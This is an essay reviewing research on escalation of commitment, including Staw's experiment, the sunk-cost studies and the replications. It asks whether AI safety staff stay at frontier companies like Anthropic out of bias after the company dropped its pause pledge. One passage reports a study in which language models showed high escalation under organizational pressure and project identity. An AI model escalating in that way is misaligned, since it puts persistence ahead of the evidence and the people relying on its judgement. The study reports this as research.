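# Escalation of commitment among AI safety staff: why people keep backing an employer's strategy they chose

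## What is escalation of commitment, and why might it affect AI safety staff?

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing an investment of money, time or effort in a course of action after negative feedback, beyond what its future prospects justify. Psychologists and management researchers have studied the tendency since 1976, when Barry Staw reported that business students put more money into a failing venture if they had chosen it themselves. Most of the work since then concerns projects and budgets, but on AI safety forums, critics of the big AI companies have started to list escalation among the reasons people who worry about AI keep working at them.

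Suppose a researcher joined Anthropic in 2024 to make its models safer. She accepted the frontier-presence premise, the belief that safety-minded people gain real influence over AI risk by working at a frontier AI company like Anthropic, one that builds the most advanced models. (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, restated a version of this premise for the company as a whole in an October 2026 reply, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).) She told friends that joining was the right move, and one of them then joined too.

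Part of her case was the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In the original version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". She still works there, which raises the question of whether her staying is escalation of commitment.

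### The definition and its parts

Researchers use the term in two ways. Staw's 1997 definition, reproduced on a Taylor & Francis page of excerpts, describes a situation in which someone has suffered losses, can persist or withdraw, and cannot be sure what either choice will bring. Kelly and Milkman, in their encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, reserve the term for the error of investing further despite objective evidence that continuing is unwise. They add that committing more to a failing investment is often the best thing to do. Anyone who stays in a job after bad news about it fits Staw's definition, but showing that they are making Kelly and Milkman's error requires much more evidence. From here on, "escalation" refers only to that error.

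The situation has five parts. A person chooses a course of action and spends resources on it, which Kelly and Milkman say can include mental and emotional energy. The person then gets negative feedback, meaning evidence that the course is going worse than they expected when they chose it. They cannot tell whether more effort would fix the problem, and they can still withdraw.

The uncertainty matters because there would be little to decide without it, since hardly anyone would keep investing in a project that was sure to fail. Feedback is negative when results fall short of what a person originally expected, so an event that is bad news for one employee can be just what a colleague expected.

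### Why past spending should not count

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) illustrates this with two friends who plan to go to a football game. One won a free ticket, and the other paid $12 for his. When a blizzard begins, the man with the free ticket decides that the cold would outweigh the pleasure of the game and stays home, but his friend wants to go so that he doesn't waste his money. The $12 is gone whether he goes or not, so both men face the same choice between staying home and watching football in the snow.

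The standard economic rule is to compare options by their future costs and benefits and ignore what has already been spent. Suppose the safety researcher expects a net value of *S* from staying and *L* from leaving, and has already put in *K*. If she counts what she has put in, staying is worth *S* − *K* and leaving is worth *L* − *K*. Because *K* is subtracted from both, it doesn't affect which is larger. She should stay if *S* is larger and leave if *L* is larger, whether she has been there for two years or ten.

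People do not reliably follow the rule, although the well-known early evidence is mixed. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and then a $50 trip to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more, and that both trips fell on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, which may have been because they had paid more for it. But 44 of 86 also chose Michigan in a variant where a radio station was giving the trip away and the student had paid nothing, so some may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip. When another 181 students answered the original question, only 61 chose Michigan, and having studied economics made no difference.

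Arkes and Blumer's theater experiment is harder to explain away. A ticket seller randomly charged season-ticket buyers the full $15 or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. However, the experiment included only 54 buyers, and the difference disappeared in the second half of the season.

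In the scenario closest to a career, students played the president of an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. The work was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Forty-one of 48 students would have spent the rest of the money. When the company had spent nothing yet and an employee proposed using the last $1 million of research funds to start such a plane, 10 of 60 would have gone ahead.

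Arkes and Blumer then asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Students told that money had already been spent on it gave an average of 41 out of 100, and those told of no earlier spending gave 34. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate encouraged people to continue or resulted from their decision to continue. Either way, past spending can affect a decision through the forecast. An employee whose *S* has risen this way passes the economic test on her own figures and will sincerely say that she is thinking only about the future.

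The airline comparison also has a weakness that bears on jobs. The president whose project is nearly finished can get a $10 million plane for roughly $1 million more. Arkes and Blumer never offered that bargain to students whose scenario involved no earlier spending. Those students could have a $1 million plane for $1 million or, in a follow-up, a $10 million plane for $10 million. If earlier spending has made the next step cheaper, that is a good reason to take it.

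### Three explanations for staying

An employee who stays after bad news may be doing so because of bias. If so, the years she has already given, or the friend who followed her there, influence her decision directly or make her more optimistic about how things will turn out. She would turn down the same job if she were offered it today with the same skills and information but no past choice to defend.

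She may also be persisting on good grounds. Arkes and Blumer discuss a person who has waited a long time for a bus, and accept that waiting longer can be rational because it raises the chance that the bus will come. In *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988) simulated repeated funding decisions and produced the familiar pattern of spending past the point where benefits equal costs, without any decision error. Hindsight is also a problem. According to a student summary by Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti, Staw himself asked in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action* (1981) whether commitment leads people into error or whether observers only apply the label to decisions that turned out badly.

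Or she may never have doubted the strategy. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, drawn by its founding mission. A company that attracts people who already accept its strategy will have many staff who stay calm through events that outsiders regard as refutations, even if nobody's judgment has been distorted. The pause pledge is an example. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a staff member's personal post, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. In February 2026, someone who had joined with that understanding lost nothing they had been counting on.

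Outsiders find these explanations hard to tell apart, as an exchange in September 2026 showed. Jacob Coxon, who worked at Anthropic on pretraining (the first, largest stage of training a model) rather than safety, resigned and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, said that Anthropic was trying its best, and conceded that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) presents the two men as reaching opposite conclusions about the same argument, that a less careful rival would take the lead if Anthropic stopped.

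Kelly and Milkman say that people who have committed to a choice are likely to ignore or underweight evidence against it. Hubinger's post acknowledged such evidence and gave it weight, which somewhat weakens the case that Hubinger was biased. But it cannot settle the question, because the economic rule depends on what Hubinger could achieve elsewhere, which the post doesn't discuss.

### From an investment to a job

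The parts of an investment decision carry over to an employee's decision fairly directly.

| Part | The airline president | The safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen course | Build the radar-proof plane | Work on safety inside a frontier company |
| Resources already spent | $10 million | Years of work, and the other careers that she passed up |
| Negative feedback | A rival sells a better plane | The company drops a commitment that she had relied on |
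| Uncertainty | Whether the finished plane would make money | Whether another year would change any decision that the company makes |
| Choice | Spend the last 10% or stop | Stay, or leave for other work |

For a member of an AI company's safety staff, "investing more" can mean staying another year, persuading a friend to apply, or staking her credibility on a public defence of the company. It can also mean lowering her standard for what counts as influence, which is the easiest form to miss. She may have joined to help secure firm limits on what the company trains, but now count it as a success when a manager reads her memo. Any of these can be sensible. People learn on the job that influence is slower than they had imagined, and it is reasonable to revise a naive target. These investments are escalation only if they go beyond what the strategy's prospects justify.

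A public statement is not in itself escalation. Joe Carlsmith, who left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, set out his thinking about the company in a long post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. A statement made at the outset records a person's expectations, and readers can later compare them with what happened.

The idea of sunk costs fits less well in other places, first because some of what an employee has put into a job is not sunk. Her knowledge of the company's systems, and the trust of the people who run them, make her next year more productive than a newcomer's, and she would lose part of that by leaving. That loss lies in the future, so it should count in her decision. The psychologist Caryl Rusbult included this kind of investment in her model of why people stay in jobs and relationships. In EBSCO's summary, "investment size" relates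 to what a person would lose by ending the commitment. This complicates the use of the sunk cost rule in career decisions. NIH's *Sunk Cost Fallacy*, a page of careers advice, applies the rule to big life decisions such as staying in an expensive graduate program, and Arkes and Blumer mention the person who cannot leave a terrible job after a year of training for it.

So does unvested pay. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reported that he left two months before it would have vested. Shares that an employee will receive only by staying are a future benefit, so a person who stays for them, whether out of greed or to support a family, is not honoring a sunk cost.

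The feedback is also much less clear than news that a rival has built a better plane. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it also assessed the old one. It said the old policy had pushed the company to build stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. But the capability thresholds had proved too ambiguous to create much agreement about risk, and government action had been slow. Anthropic was judging its own work, but the failures it admitted are substantial. More favourable news came on 30 November 2026, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.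 Employees looking for a reason to stay or to leave could find either in this record.

The default also differs. The airline president has to authorize the last million, but an employee invests another month just by staying in the job, and may never face a moment that feels like a decision.

### What anyone has measured

Applying this research to AI safety staff is an inference. Most of the psychology research uses investment scenarios, often with students deciding what to do with imaginary money. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon made this criticism of two standard pieces of advice for managing escalation. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, they tested both in a working organization and found conditional support for one and none for the other. There is also field research. In *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do*, Sleesman describes a review that included founders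 of failing businesses, government agencies and climbers on Everest, but he mentions no setting where people joined an organization to change its direction.

Searches of arXiv and the open web in early December 2026 found no study that measures escalation of commitment among staff at AI companies. The searches did not include PubMed, so they may have missed a paper in a psychology or medical journal. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, has invited employees of six frontier developers to take an anonymous survey. It plans a report, which might cover escalation of commitment.

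The closest published work covers related topics. AI practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described "ethical fatigue", the strain of holding to a moral commitment that their organization undervalues, and the researchers concluded that repeated conflict of this kind leads to disengagement, resignation or rationalization. Escalation theory would predict something like rationalization, but resignation is the opposite of escalation. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) surveyed computer science students in Canada and the United States, before they had invested anything in an employer. Among those who had applied to a company despite some concern about its activities, only 55% said explicitly that the concern made them less likely to apply. In their comments, 18% of respondents gave answers that the researchers classed as moral disengagement, such as playing down the harm. If applicants already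 reason like this, an employee who reasons the same way five years later may have brought the habit along rather than developed it through years of investment.

One paper, *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), tested language models for escalation of commitment in 6,500 trials. It found no consistent escalation under the standard conditions that produce it in people, but high escalation in over 97% of trials that added organizational pressure and a personal identity tied to the project. These results are not direct evidence about the people who build such models. A direct test would have to follow employees who joined because of a commitment like the pause pledge, along with colleagues who joined for other reasons, and compare how each group judged the company before and after it dropped the pledge.

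## Do people invest more in a failing plan because they chose it?

The safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024 chose the company herself. Suppose a colleague on her team arrived when Anthropic bought the start-up they worked for, and so never made that choice. Both learn in February 2026 that the company has dropped its pause pledge. If people back a failing plan more strongly because they chose it, we would expect her to be slower to leave than her colleague, even if both have the same evidence and job prospects.

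Psychologists use the term "responsibility effect" to mean that people invest more in a failing plan when they chose it than when someone else did. The idea relies heavily on Staw's 1976 experiment, which other researchers have tried to repeat with mixed results.

### Staw's experiment

Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* describes a role-playing exercise with 240 business students at the University of Illinois. Each student played a financial officer at the A & S Company, a fictional maker of home and industrial appliances. In the scenario, set in 1967, the company's two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, had both gone from healthy profits to small losses over ten years. The directors wanted to put an extra $10 million into research and development, and all of it had to go to one division.

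Half of the students made that decision and wrote a short explanation of it. The other half read that another financial officer had already made it.

The case then jumped forward five years. Some students read that the division with the extra money had returned to profit while the other had declined further. The rest read that the funded division was now losing more than $4 million a year while the other was earning more than $1 million. Every student then had $20 million to divide between the two divisions in any proportion. Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

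| Who made the first choice | Given to that division after bad results | Given to that division after good results |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $13.0 million | $9.2 million |
| Another officer | about $9.5 million | about $8.4 million |

The first row comes from *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), which restates Staw's averages as 64.8% and 46.0% of the $20 million. The second row is calculated from the first row and Staw's test statistics, which *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) restates. The calculation assumes that the four groups were about the same size.

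Students who had chosen the failing division gave it nearly two-thirds of the new money, about $3.5 million more than students who had inherited it. After good results, having made the choice was worth only about $0.8 million. Subtracting one gap from the other gives the interaction of responsibility and feedback, which is the extra difference that choosing makes when the news is bad:

(13.0 − 9.5) − (9.2 − 8.4) = 2.7

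Staw got an *F* statistic of 5.56 and a *p*-value of 0.019 for this interaction. If bad news made no difference to the effect of choosing, an interaction at least this large would turn up by chance about 2% of the time.

The interaction matters more than the other differences in the table because those have ordinary explanations. Students who made the first choice gave their division more money whatever the results, but they had picked the division they thought better, while many of those who inherited a choice would have picked the other one. Students also gave more to a division that was doing badly than to one doing well, perhaps because they thought it needed the money more. Neither explanation readily accounts for why choosing mattered four times as much after bad results as after good ones.

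Staw's explanation was self-justification, which means acting or reasoning so that an earlier decision looks right to oneself or to others. Someone whose choice has failed can avoid admitting it by investing in the division again and hoping it recovers. People have nothing to defend if their choice worked out, and they can drop a failure they inherited without embarrassment.

Even taken at face value, the experiment did not show that anyone made a mistake. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, Staw's students could not work out which division would earn more from the new money, because they had only past sales and earnings and a short description of each. A student might reasonably have thought that research pays off slowly, or that a division with losses of $4 million needed new products. Staw nevertheless told the students they had enough information to decide. The gap between the two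 groups of students is suspicious because both read the same figures, and who spent the first $10 million has no bearing on what the next $20 million will earn.

### When the bad news keeps coming

Staw's students made only one follow-up decision, but employees may face the same decision repeatedly, so it matters whether the effect lasts. In 1977, Staw and Frederick Fox had participants make a series of allocations and found that the effect of having made the first choice did not persist. Armstrong and colleagues cite two later experiments, by McCain (1986) and by Garland and Newport (1991), as evidence that people reinvest in a failing course at first but stop as bad results accumulate.

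If the same holds at work, having chosen the job might explain why someone stays after the first disappointment, but it would not explain well why they stay after the sixth. The comparison is loose, though, because laboratory rounds follow one another within an hour and give results in clear figures, while a company may go months between pieces of bad news, with good news in between. An employee who sees each setback as the first of its kind may never lose their attachment as Staw and Fox's participants did.

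### The first replications

By the early 1990s many researchers regarded the result as secure. Armstrong and colleagues cite Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982), who found that responsibility for an earlier decision also increased commitment in personnel decisions. Armstrong and colleagues knew of only one failed direct replication, which Ming Singer and Alan Singer reported in papers from 1985 and 1986.

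The Singers repeated only the condition in which Staw had found the most reinvestment, where participants choose a division and then learn that it is failing. Their 96 participants gave it 46% of the money on average, compared with 64.8% in Staw's experiment. The 46% is about what Staw's students gave a failing division that somebody else had chosen. But the Singers could not say whether choosing had made a difference, because they had no group that inherited the failing division, and such a group might have given it even less.

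Armstrong and colleagues expected to find the effect when they adapted the exercise to marketing. They got the original materials from Staw, moved the dates forward by 14 years, and changed the $10 million from research spending to advertising or product design. All 365 participants, most of them undergraduates, made the first choice themselves. The results covered five years in some versions and five quarters in others. Advertising is supposed to work quickly, so five bad years should show that it isn't working, while someone who has seen only five bad quarters might still hope for a recovery.

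| Decision and participants | Period | Number | Reinvested after bad results | Reinvested after good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, MBA students | Years | 79 | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Years | 26 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Quarters | 28 | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates | Years | 56 | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates | Quarters | 49 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
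| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates | Years | 59 | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates | Quarters | 68 | 47.5% | 56.3% |

Staw's participants had put much more into their own choice after bad results than after good ones. Here, participants put in more after bad results in only two of the seven comparisons, both with quarterly advertising results, and neither difference was statistically significant. Averaged over all seven, they reinvested 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones.

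Some of these groups were very small, and a comparison of 26 people could easily miss a real difference, but the seven together are harder to dismiss. Armstrong and colleagues showed that people who choose a plan do not generally put more into it when it fails than when it succeeds. Like the Singers, though, they had no participants who inherited the first choice, so they did not test the responsibility effect.

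Participants typically said they wanted to spread the money because they were unsure, or to avoid an abrupt change until they knew more. Of the 38 MBA students whose division had done badly, only three said they were sticking with it because they did not want to give up yet. People may not know or admit their motives, but these are sensible things to do with two struggling divisions and too little information. In the product design experiment, 61% of participants said they would have liked more information.

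### The replications since 2021

Three recent experiments did compare people who made the first choice with people who inherited it.

Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), translated Staw's case into Polish and ran it online. They recruited 425 people through social media, word of mouth and a paid panel, then excluded those who took less than 200 seconds or more than 3,000, leaving 365. Participants who had made the first choice did not allocate significantly more or less money to the division than those who had not (*F* = 0.05, *p* = 0.828). There was also no significant interaction between having made that choice and the division's performance (*F* = 0.15, *p* = 0.704). Only performance affected the allocations, and successful divisions got more money than failing ones.

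Białek and colleagues describe that last result as consistent with Staw's, but the students in Staw's study tended to do the opposite, giving more money to failing divisions.

Participants' pay did not depend on their decisions, so the researchers also checked whether people had bothered to think. Only 40 participants took the easy option of splitting the money equally, and excluding them did not change the results. Scores on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking did not predict how much people reinvested. This is weak evidence about whether clever people resist the responsibility effect, because the effect did not appear in this experiment.

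In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) followed standard practice in experimental economics by making participants' earnings depend on their decisions. They varied whether people were responsible for an earlier investment, whether a later signal about it was good or bad, and whether that signal came with an actual gain or loss. Participants reacted differently to a bad signal when it came with a financial loss and they had been responsible for the investment. This is evidence that responsibility matters when money is at stake. It also suggests that the effect may depend on real losses, which Staw's design could not reveal because his students never gained or lost anything. However, reacting differently to bad news does not necessarily mean investing more after it, so this supports Staw less strongly than it may first appear.

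Dhanda and colleagues ran the most informative replication, because they stayed close to Staw's English-language materials and publicly registered their plan in advance. They ran it in November 2018 with American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed 400 people's answers.

People who had made the first choice gave that division more of the $20 million than people who had inherited that choice. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals' answers vary), compared with 0.49 among Staw's students, so this part of the original result replicated well.

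Both groups gave the division less money after bad results than after good ones, which is the opposite of what Staw's students did. People who had chosen the division gave it an average of $11.49 million after good results and $8.41 million after bad ones. People who had inherited it gave an average of $9.02 million after good results and $6.99 million after bad ones. Even the people who had chosen the failing division gave more than half of the new money to its rival.

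People who had chosen the plan invested $1.4 million more than those who had inherited it after bad results, and $2.5 million more after good ones. The interaction was therefore about minus $1.1 million, compared with plus $2.7 million in Staw's data. It is not statistically significant (*F* = 1.20, *p* = 0.273), and the true value could well be zero. But those figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about minus $2.9 million to plus $0.8 million, which excludes Staw's estimate. Dhanda and colleagues report an effect size that has no sign, so readers can easily miss that their interaction is in the opposite direction to Staw's.

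The comparison among people whose division was failing defines the responsibility effect, and its result is ambiguous. The $1.4 million gap is about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with about 0.8 in Staw's experiment. This pair of groups is not among those that Dhanda and colleagues list as clearly different after correcting for multiple comparisons.

They still count the overall difference as support for self-justification. That conclusion is hard to accept because the difference was, if anything, larger among people whose choice had succeeded and who had nothing to justify. A simpler reading is that people gave more to the division they had liked from the start.

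In the same paper, Dhanda and colleagues repeated a different experiment on responsibility, by Wong and Kwong (2007). They asked 568 Americans to imagine waiting for a bus with two friends and holding one side of a $10 bet on whether it would come soon. In some versions the participant had made the bet, and in others they had taken it over from a friend. Wong and Kwong had found that responsibility had a large effect on people's willingness to continue, but Dhanda and colleagues found no sign of an effect (*F* = 0.74, *p* = 0.39).

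FORRT's online replication atlas may give a bleaker picture of Staw's experiment than the one here. Its entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists only two replication attempts, recording Białek and colleagues as a failure and Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) as mixed. It omits the partial success of Dhanda and colleagues, but also the older failures.

### Could a missing written explanation account for the Polish result?

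In Staw's experiment, students who made the first choice also had to explain it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues deliberately dropped this step because it was not part of Staw's hypothesis, and because writing about a choice could make people remember the details of the case better, which would confound the comparison.

Białek and colleagues may have weakened the effect by not asking participants to write down reasons for their choice. If people reinvest to justify themselves, a student who has written reasons on a page with his or her name on it has more to justify than someone who has clicked one of two options in an online survey. Writing may also make a role-play feel more like a real decision. The study also included no comprehension or attention checks, so some participants may hardly have registered that the first choice was theirs.

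Other evidence counts against this explanation. Armstrong and colleagues still had every participant explain the first choice in writing, yet participants put no more into failing divisions than into successful ones. This evidence is only indirect, because they had changed the topic to marketing and none of their participants inherited a choice. Dhanda and colleagues mention a written explanation only after the second allocation. If their participants wrote nothing after the first, the overall effect of choosing can appear without a written explanation beforehand.

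The results also changed for participants who inherited the first choice. In Staw's study, they gave about $1 million more to a failing division than to a successful one. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, they gave about $2 million less. The written step cannot have caused that change, because these participants had no choice of their own to explain in either version. Something else differed between Illinois students in the 1970s and online workers in 2018, perhaps how they read the case or what they thought a struggling division needed, and that difference could have affected the Polish participants too.

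The missing step may have weakened the effect of responsibility in the Polish experiment, but it probably does not explain the whole failure. Rerunning Staw's case and deciding at random who has to write an explanation would test this, but none of these replications did that.

### How much confidence the effect deserves

People probably invest somewhat more in a plan they chose than in one they inherited. Staw and Dhanda and colleagues both found this effect, at nearly the same size, more than forty years apart and with very different participants. The Polish experiment is serious evidence against it, because it was about 50% larger than Staw's and should have detected a difference of that size.

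The evidence is much weaker that bad news makes the difference bigger, the result that first suggested self-justification. Only Staw's experiment clearly shows it. Both large replications had a better than 80% chance of detecting an interaction as big as Staw's, and neither did. Given Martens and Orzen's result, it may still appear when people lose real money. This would be worth testing again, since employees have real things to lose.

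The responsibility effect, meaning the gap between people who chose a failing course and people who didn't, can be estimated roughly from two experiments. It was about 0.3 standard deviations in the replication by Dhanda and colleagues. In the Polish experiment, the reported statistics imply that it was no more than about 0.06 in either direction. The average is around 0.15, with a margin of error from just below zero to about 0.35. In Staw's exercise, an effect of 0.15 would be about $700,000 out of $20 million, a fifth of what he estimated.

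An effect of that size would be hard to see in any one person's decision to stay in a job. If Staw's original result holds, the researcher who chose Anthropic and the colleague who arrived with the start-up should have been similarly loyal before February 2026, and their loyalty should have begun to differ once the company dropped its pledge. If the newer results are right, the researcher was probably a little more attached to the company all along, and the bad news would not have widened the gap.

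## Is it self-justification, fear of loss or preference?

Staw thought that people put more into a failing plan they chose because they want to show that they were right. Later researchers proposed other reasons. People may be gambling to avoid a loss, they may have preferred the plan from the start, or they may misjudge the evidence about it. Bad news may also make them want to act, and investing again is one way to do that.

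Preference is the best-supported explanation of the responsibility effect, and it may work partly by biasing how people judge evidence. Some direct evidence supports self-justification, but it needs to be replicated. The evidence for fear of loss is weak.

The explanations also make different predictions about how the safety researcher who chose Anthropic and the colleague who joined when it bought their start-up will react to the dropped pause pledge.

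### Self-justification

Staw's explanation draws on Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. They cannot undo what they did, so they usually change what they believe. In *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment*, Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues (2008) recount how Staw and Fox extended this idea in 1977 to suggest that someone who has picked a bad project can also relieve the discomfort by investing in it again.

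On this account, bad news should have the strongest effect when it reflects on the person who receives it. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a 1986 study of such feedback by Brockner and colleagues for the idea that people see giving up as a personal threat when their skill as decision-makers is in doubt. A loss clearly due to bad luck should produce less escalation than an equal loss that makes someone look foolish.

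In a 1992 review, Joel Brockner defended self-justification as an explanation for escalation. He found little evidence that any theory proposed to replace it did better, but expected that combining it with other theories would explain escalation more fully. However, much of the evidence for self-justification came from comparing people who had made a choice with people who had inherited one. The most serious objection to that comparison, published in 2009, is that it doesn't separate responsibility for a choice from preference for it.

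Sivanathan and colleagues ran a more direct test. If people reinvest because a failure threatens their self-image, relieving the threat should reduce reinvestment, even though the facts about the project stay the same. In their first experiment, 80 American undergraduates played Staw's financial officer, with a $50 bonus for whoever made the best decision in each group of 50. All learned that the division they had chosen was doing badly. Some filled in a self-esteem questionnaire before dividing the next $20 million. Those with high self-esteem gave less to the failing division than those with low self-esteem.

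High self-esteem may go along with other traits that make people quicker to cut their losses, so that result is only suggestive. In the second experiment, people given a chance to affirm a value important to them also reinvested less. In the third, people who affirmed their creativity put less into the failing division, but people who affirmed their decision-making ability put in more. Sivanathan and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that reminding people of a skill they have just failed at makes the failure hurt more.

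Fear of loss and preference don't easily explain that pattern, because thinking about their own creativity doesn't change how much money people have lost or which division they liked. But the evidence is three experiments by one team, in a field where Staw's best-known result has not held up well, so it needs a large replication before anyone relies on it.

If self-justification is the cause, the researcher will respond to the dropped pledge by defending Anthropic more strongly or taking on more work there. The effect should be strongest if she reads the news as proof that she was naive to join, and weaker if the change had nothing to do with her judgement, for instance if a new law had forced it on the company. Her colleague has no decision to defend and should react less. The third experiment also suggests that a manager who praises her judgement in joining may strengthen her commitment,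 while one who praises her research may make it easier for her to reconsider.

### Fear of loss

Under prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains and accept them when choosing between losses. Glen Whyte applied the theory to escalation in 1986, arguing that a decision after negative feedback "will be construed as a choice between losses" (quoted in Wallis and Wallis, *Descriptive Asymmetries In Evaluative vs Non-Evaluative Framing of The Dollar Auction*).

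Suppose a manager has lost $100,000 on a project. She can stop, or she can put in another $100,000 for an even chance of getting all $200,000 back. Her expected loss is $100,000 either way. But according to prospect theory, the second $100,000 hurts less than the first. As a simple illustration, let the pain of a loss be the square root of its size in thousands of dollars:

- Stopping: √100 = 10
- Continuing: 0.5 × √200 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 7.1

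She continues because continuing hurts less. She would do so even if the chance of success were only 30%, because 0.7 × √200 is about 9.9, still below 10. Her expected loss would then be $140,000, which is $40,000 more than if she stopped.

Now suppose a new manager takes over and counts gains and losses from today. If he stops, he gains and loses nothing. If he continues, he has an even chance of ending up $100,000 ahead or $100,000 behind. Prospect theory also holds that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. If it hurts twice as much, continuing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so he stops.

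*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) describes how prospect theory explains the responsibility effect. People who made the first investment see the bad results as their own loss, and people who inherited it don't. So a manager who made the investment and one who inherited it can make opposite decisions from the same figures, even though neither is trying to look good.

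One way to test whether fear of loss explains escalation is to describe the same decision, with identical figures, in terms of either what people stand to lose or what they could gain. If fear of loss is the cause, people should persist more when they read the loss version. Self-justification gives no obvious reason to expect this difference.

Two studies of framing give prospect theory little support. Schultze and colleagues report that Barton, Duchon and Dunegan reframed the loss in 1989 and found no effect on escalation. *Framing and self-responsibility modulate brain activities in decision escalation* (2021) varied framing and responsibility. Responsible participants had an average escalation score of 0.98 under positive framing and 0.64 under negative framing, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Participants who were not responsible scored slightly higher under negative framing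 (0.81 against 0.74), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The positive description may also have made the project sound more promising, in which case the higher score reflects optimism more than an attitude to risk.

Wallis and Wallis compared fear of loss with self-justification in an online auction for a dollar. Some bidders read that they would lose money unless they bid again, while others read that they could either bid again or admit their error. The amount of bidding did not differ significantly between the two messages, but only 23 people took part, split across four versions, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

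If fear of loss drives the researcher, leaving Anthropic would feel like making a loss final, because she would have to accept that her years there achieved little. She would tend to stay and to favour long shots. A campaign to restore the pause pledge, with a small chance of making up for everything, would appeal to her more than a modest project that was likely to work. Her colleague would behave the same way if they also felt those years as a loss. On this account, the effect depends on whether people see the loss as theirs, which they can do without having chosen the job.

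### Preference

The preference effect is when people persist with an option because they like it more than others do, whether or not they chose it. Staw's experiment could not separate this from the effect of responsibility, because everyone who chose a division presumably preferred it, while only some of those who inherited it did.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that everyone gives $12 million to a failing division they like and $8 million to one they don't, regardless of who chose it. The students who made the first choice all like their division, so they each give $12 million. If half of the students who inherited the choice also like the division, that group gives $10 million on average. The experimenter would attribute the $2 million difference to responsibility, although preference caused all of it.

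*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) separated the effects of responsibility and preference in two experiments. People who had made the first choice liked it more than people who had inherited it, and people who liked it more invested more and persisted longer. Once the researchers accounted for preference, responsibility had no further effect. People who had inherited a course of action they would have favoured anyway behaved much like people who had chosen it.

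This explanation fits the replication by Dhanda and colleagues better than it fits Staw's data, where having made the original choice mattered much more after bad results than after good ones. Later experiments have not reproduced that pattern, so the worse fit with Staw's data is only a weak objection.

A better objection is that choosing something can make people like it more. Sivanathan and colleagues describe earlier work by Steele and colleagues in which people with low self-esteem rated an option more highly after choosing it in a difficult decision. If researchers measure preference after the choice, some of what they call preference may be self-justification. Comparing people with equal preferences would then hide part of the effect of choosing. Researchers can avoid this problem only by measuring preference before anyone chooses or learns what someone else has chosen.

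The self-affirmation experiments are also hard to reconcile with a pure preference account. But if a threatened self-image makes people reinvest, people who chose a failing division should put more into it than equally keen people who inherited it, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found no such difference. Perhaps affirming an important value makes everyone more willing to accept bad news, even people who chose nothing. Repeating the experiments with some participants who inherited the choice would settle this, because self-justification implies that affirmation should help only people who made the choice themselves.

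Until someone does that, preference is the better default explanation. It requires only that people tend to choose what they like, and it doesn't imply that anyone is making a mistake, since a person may like an option for good reasons.

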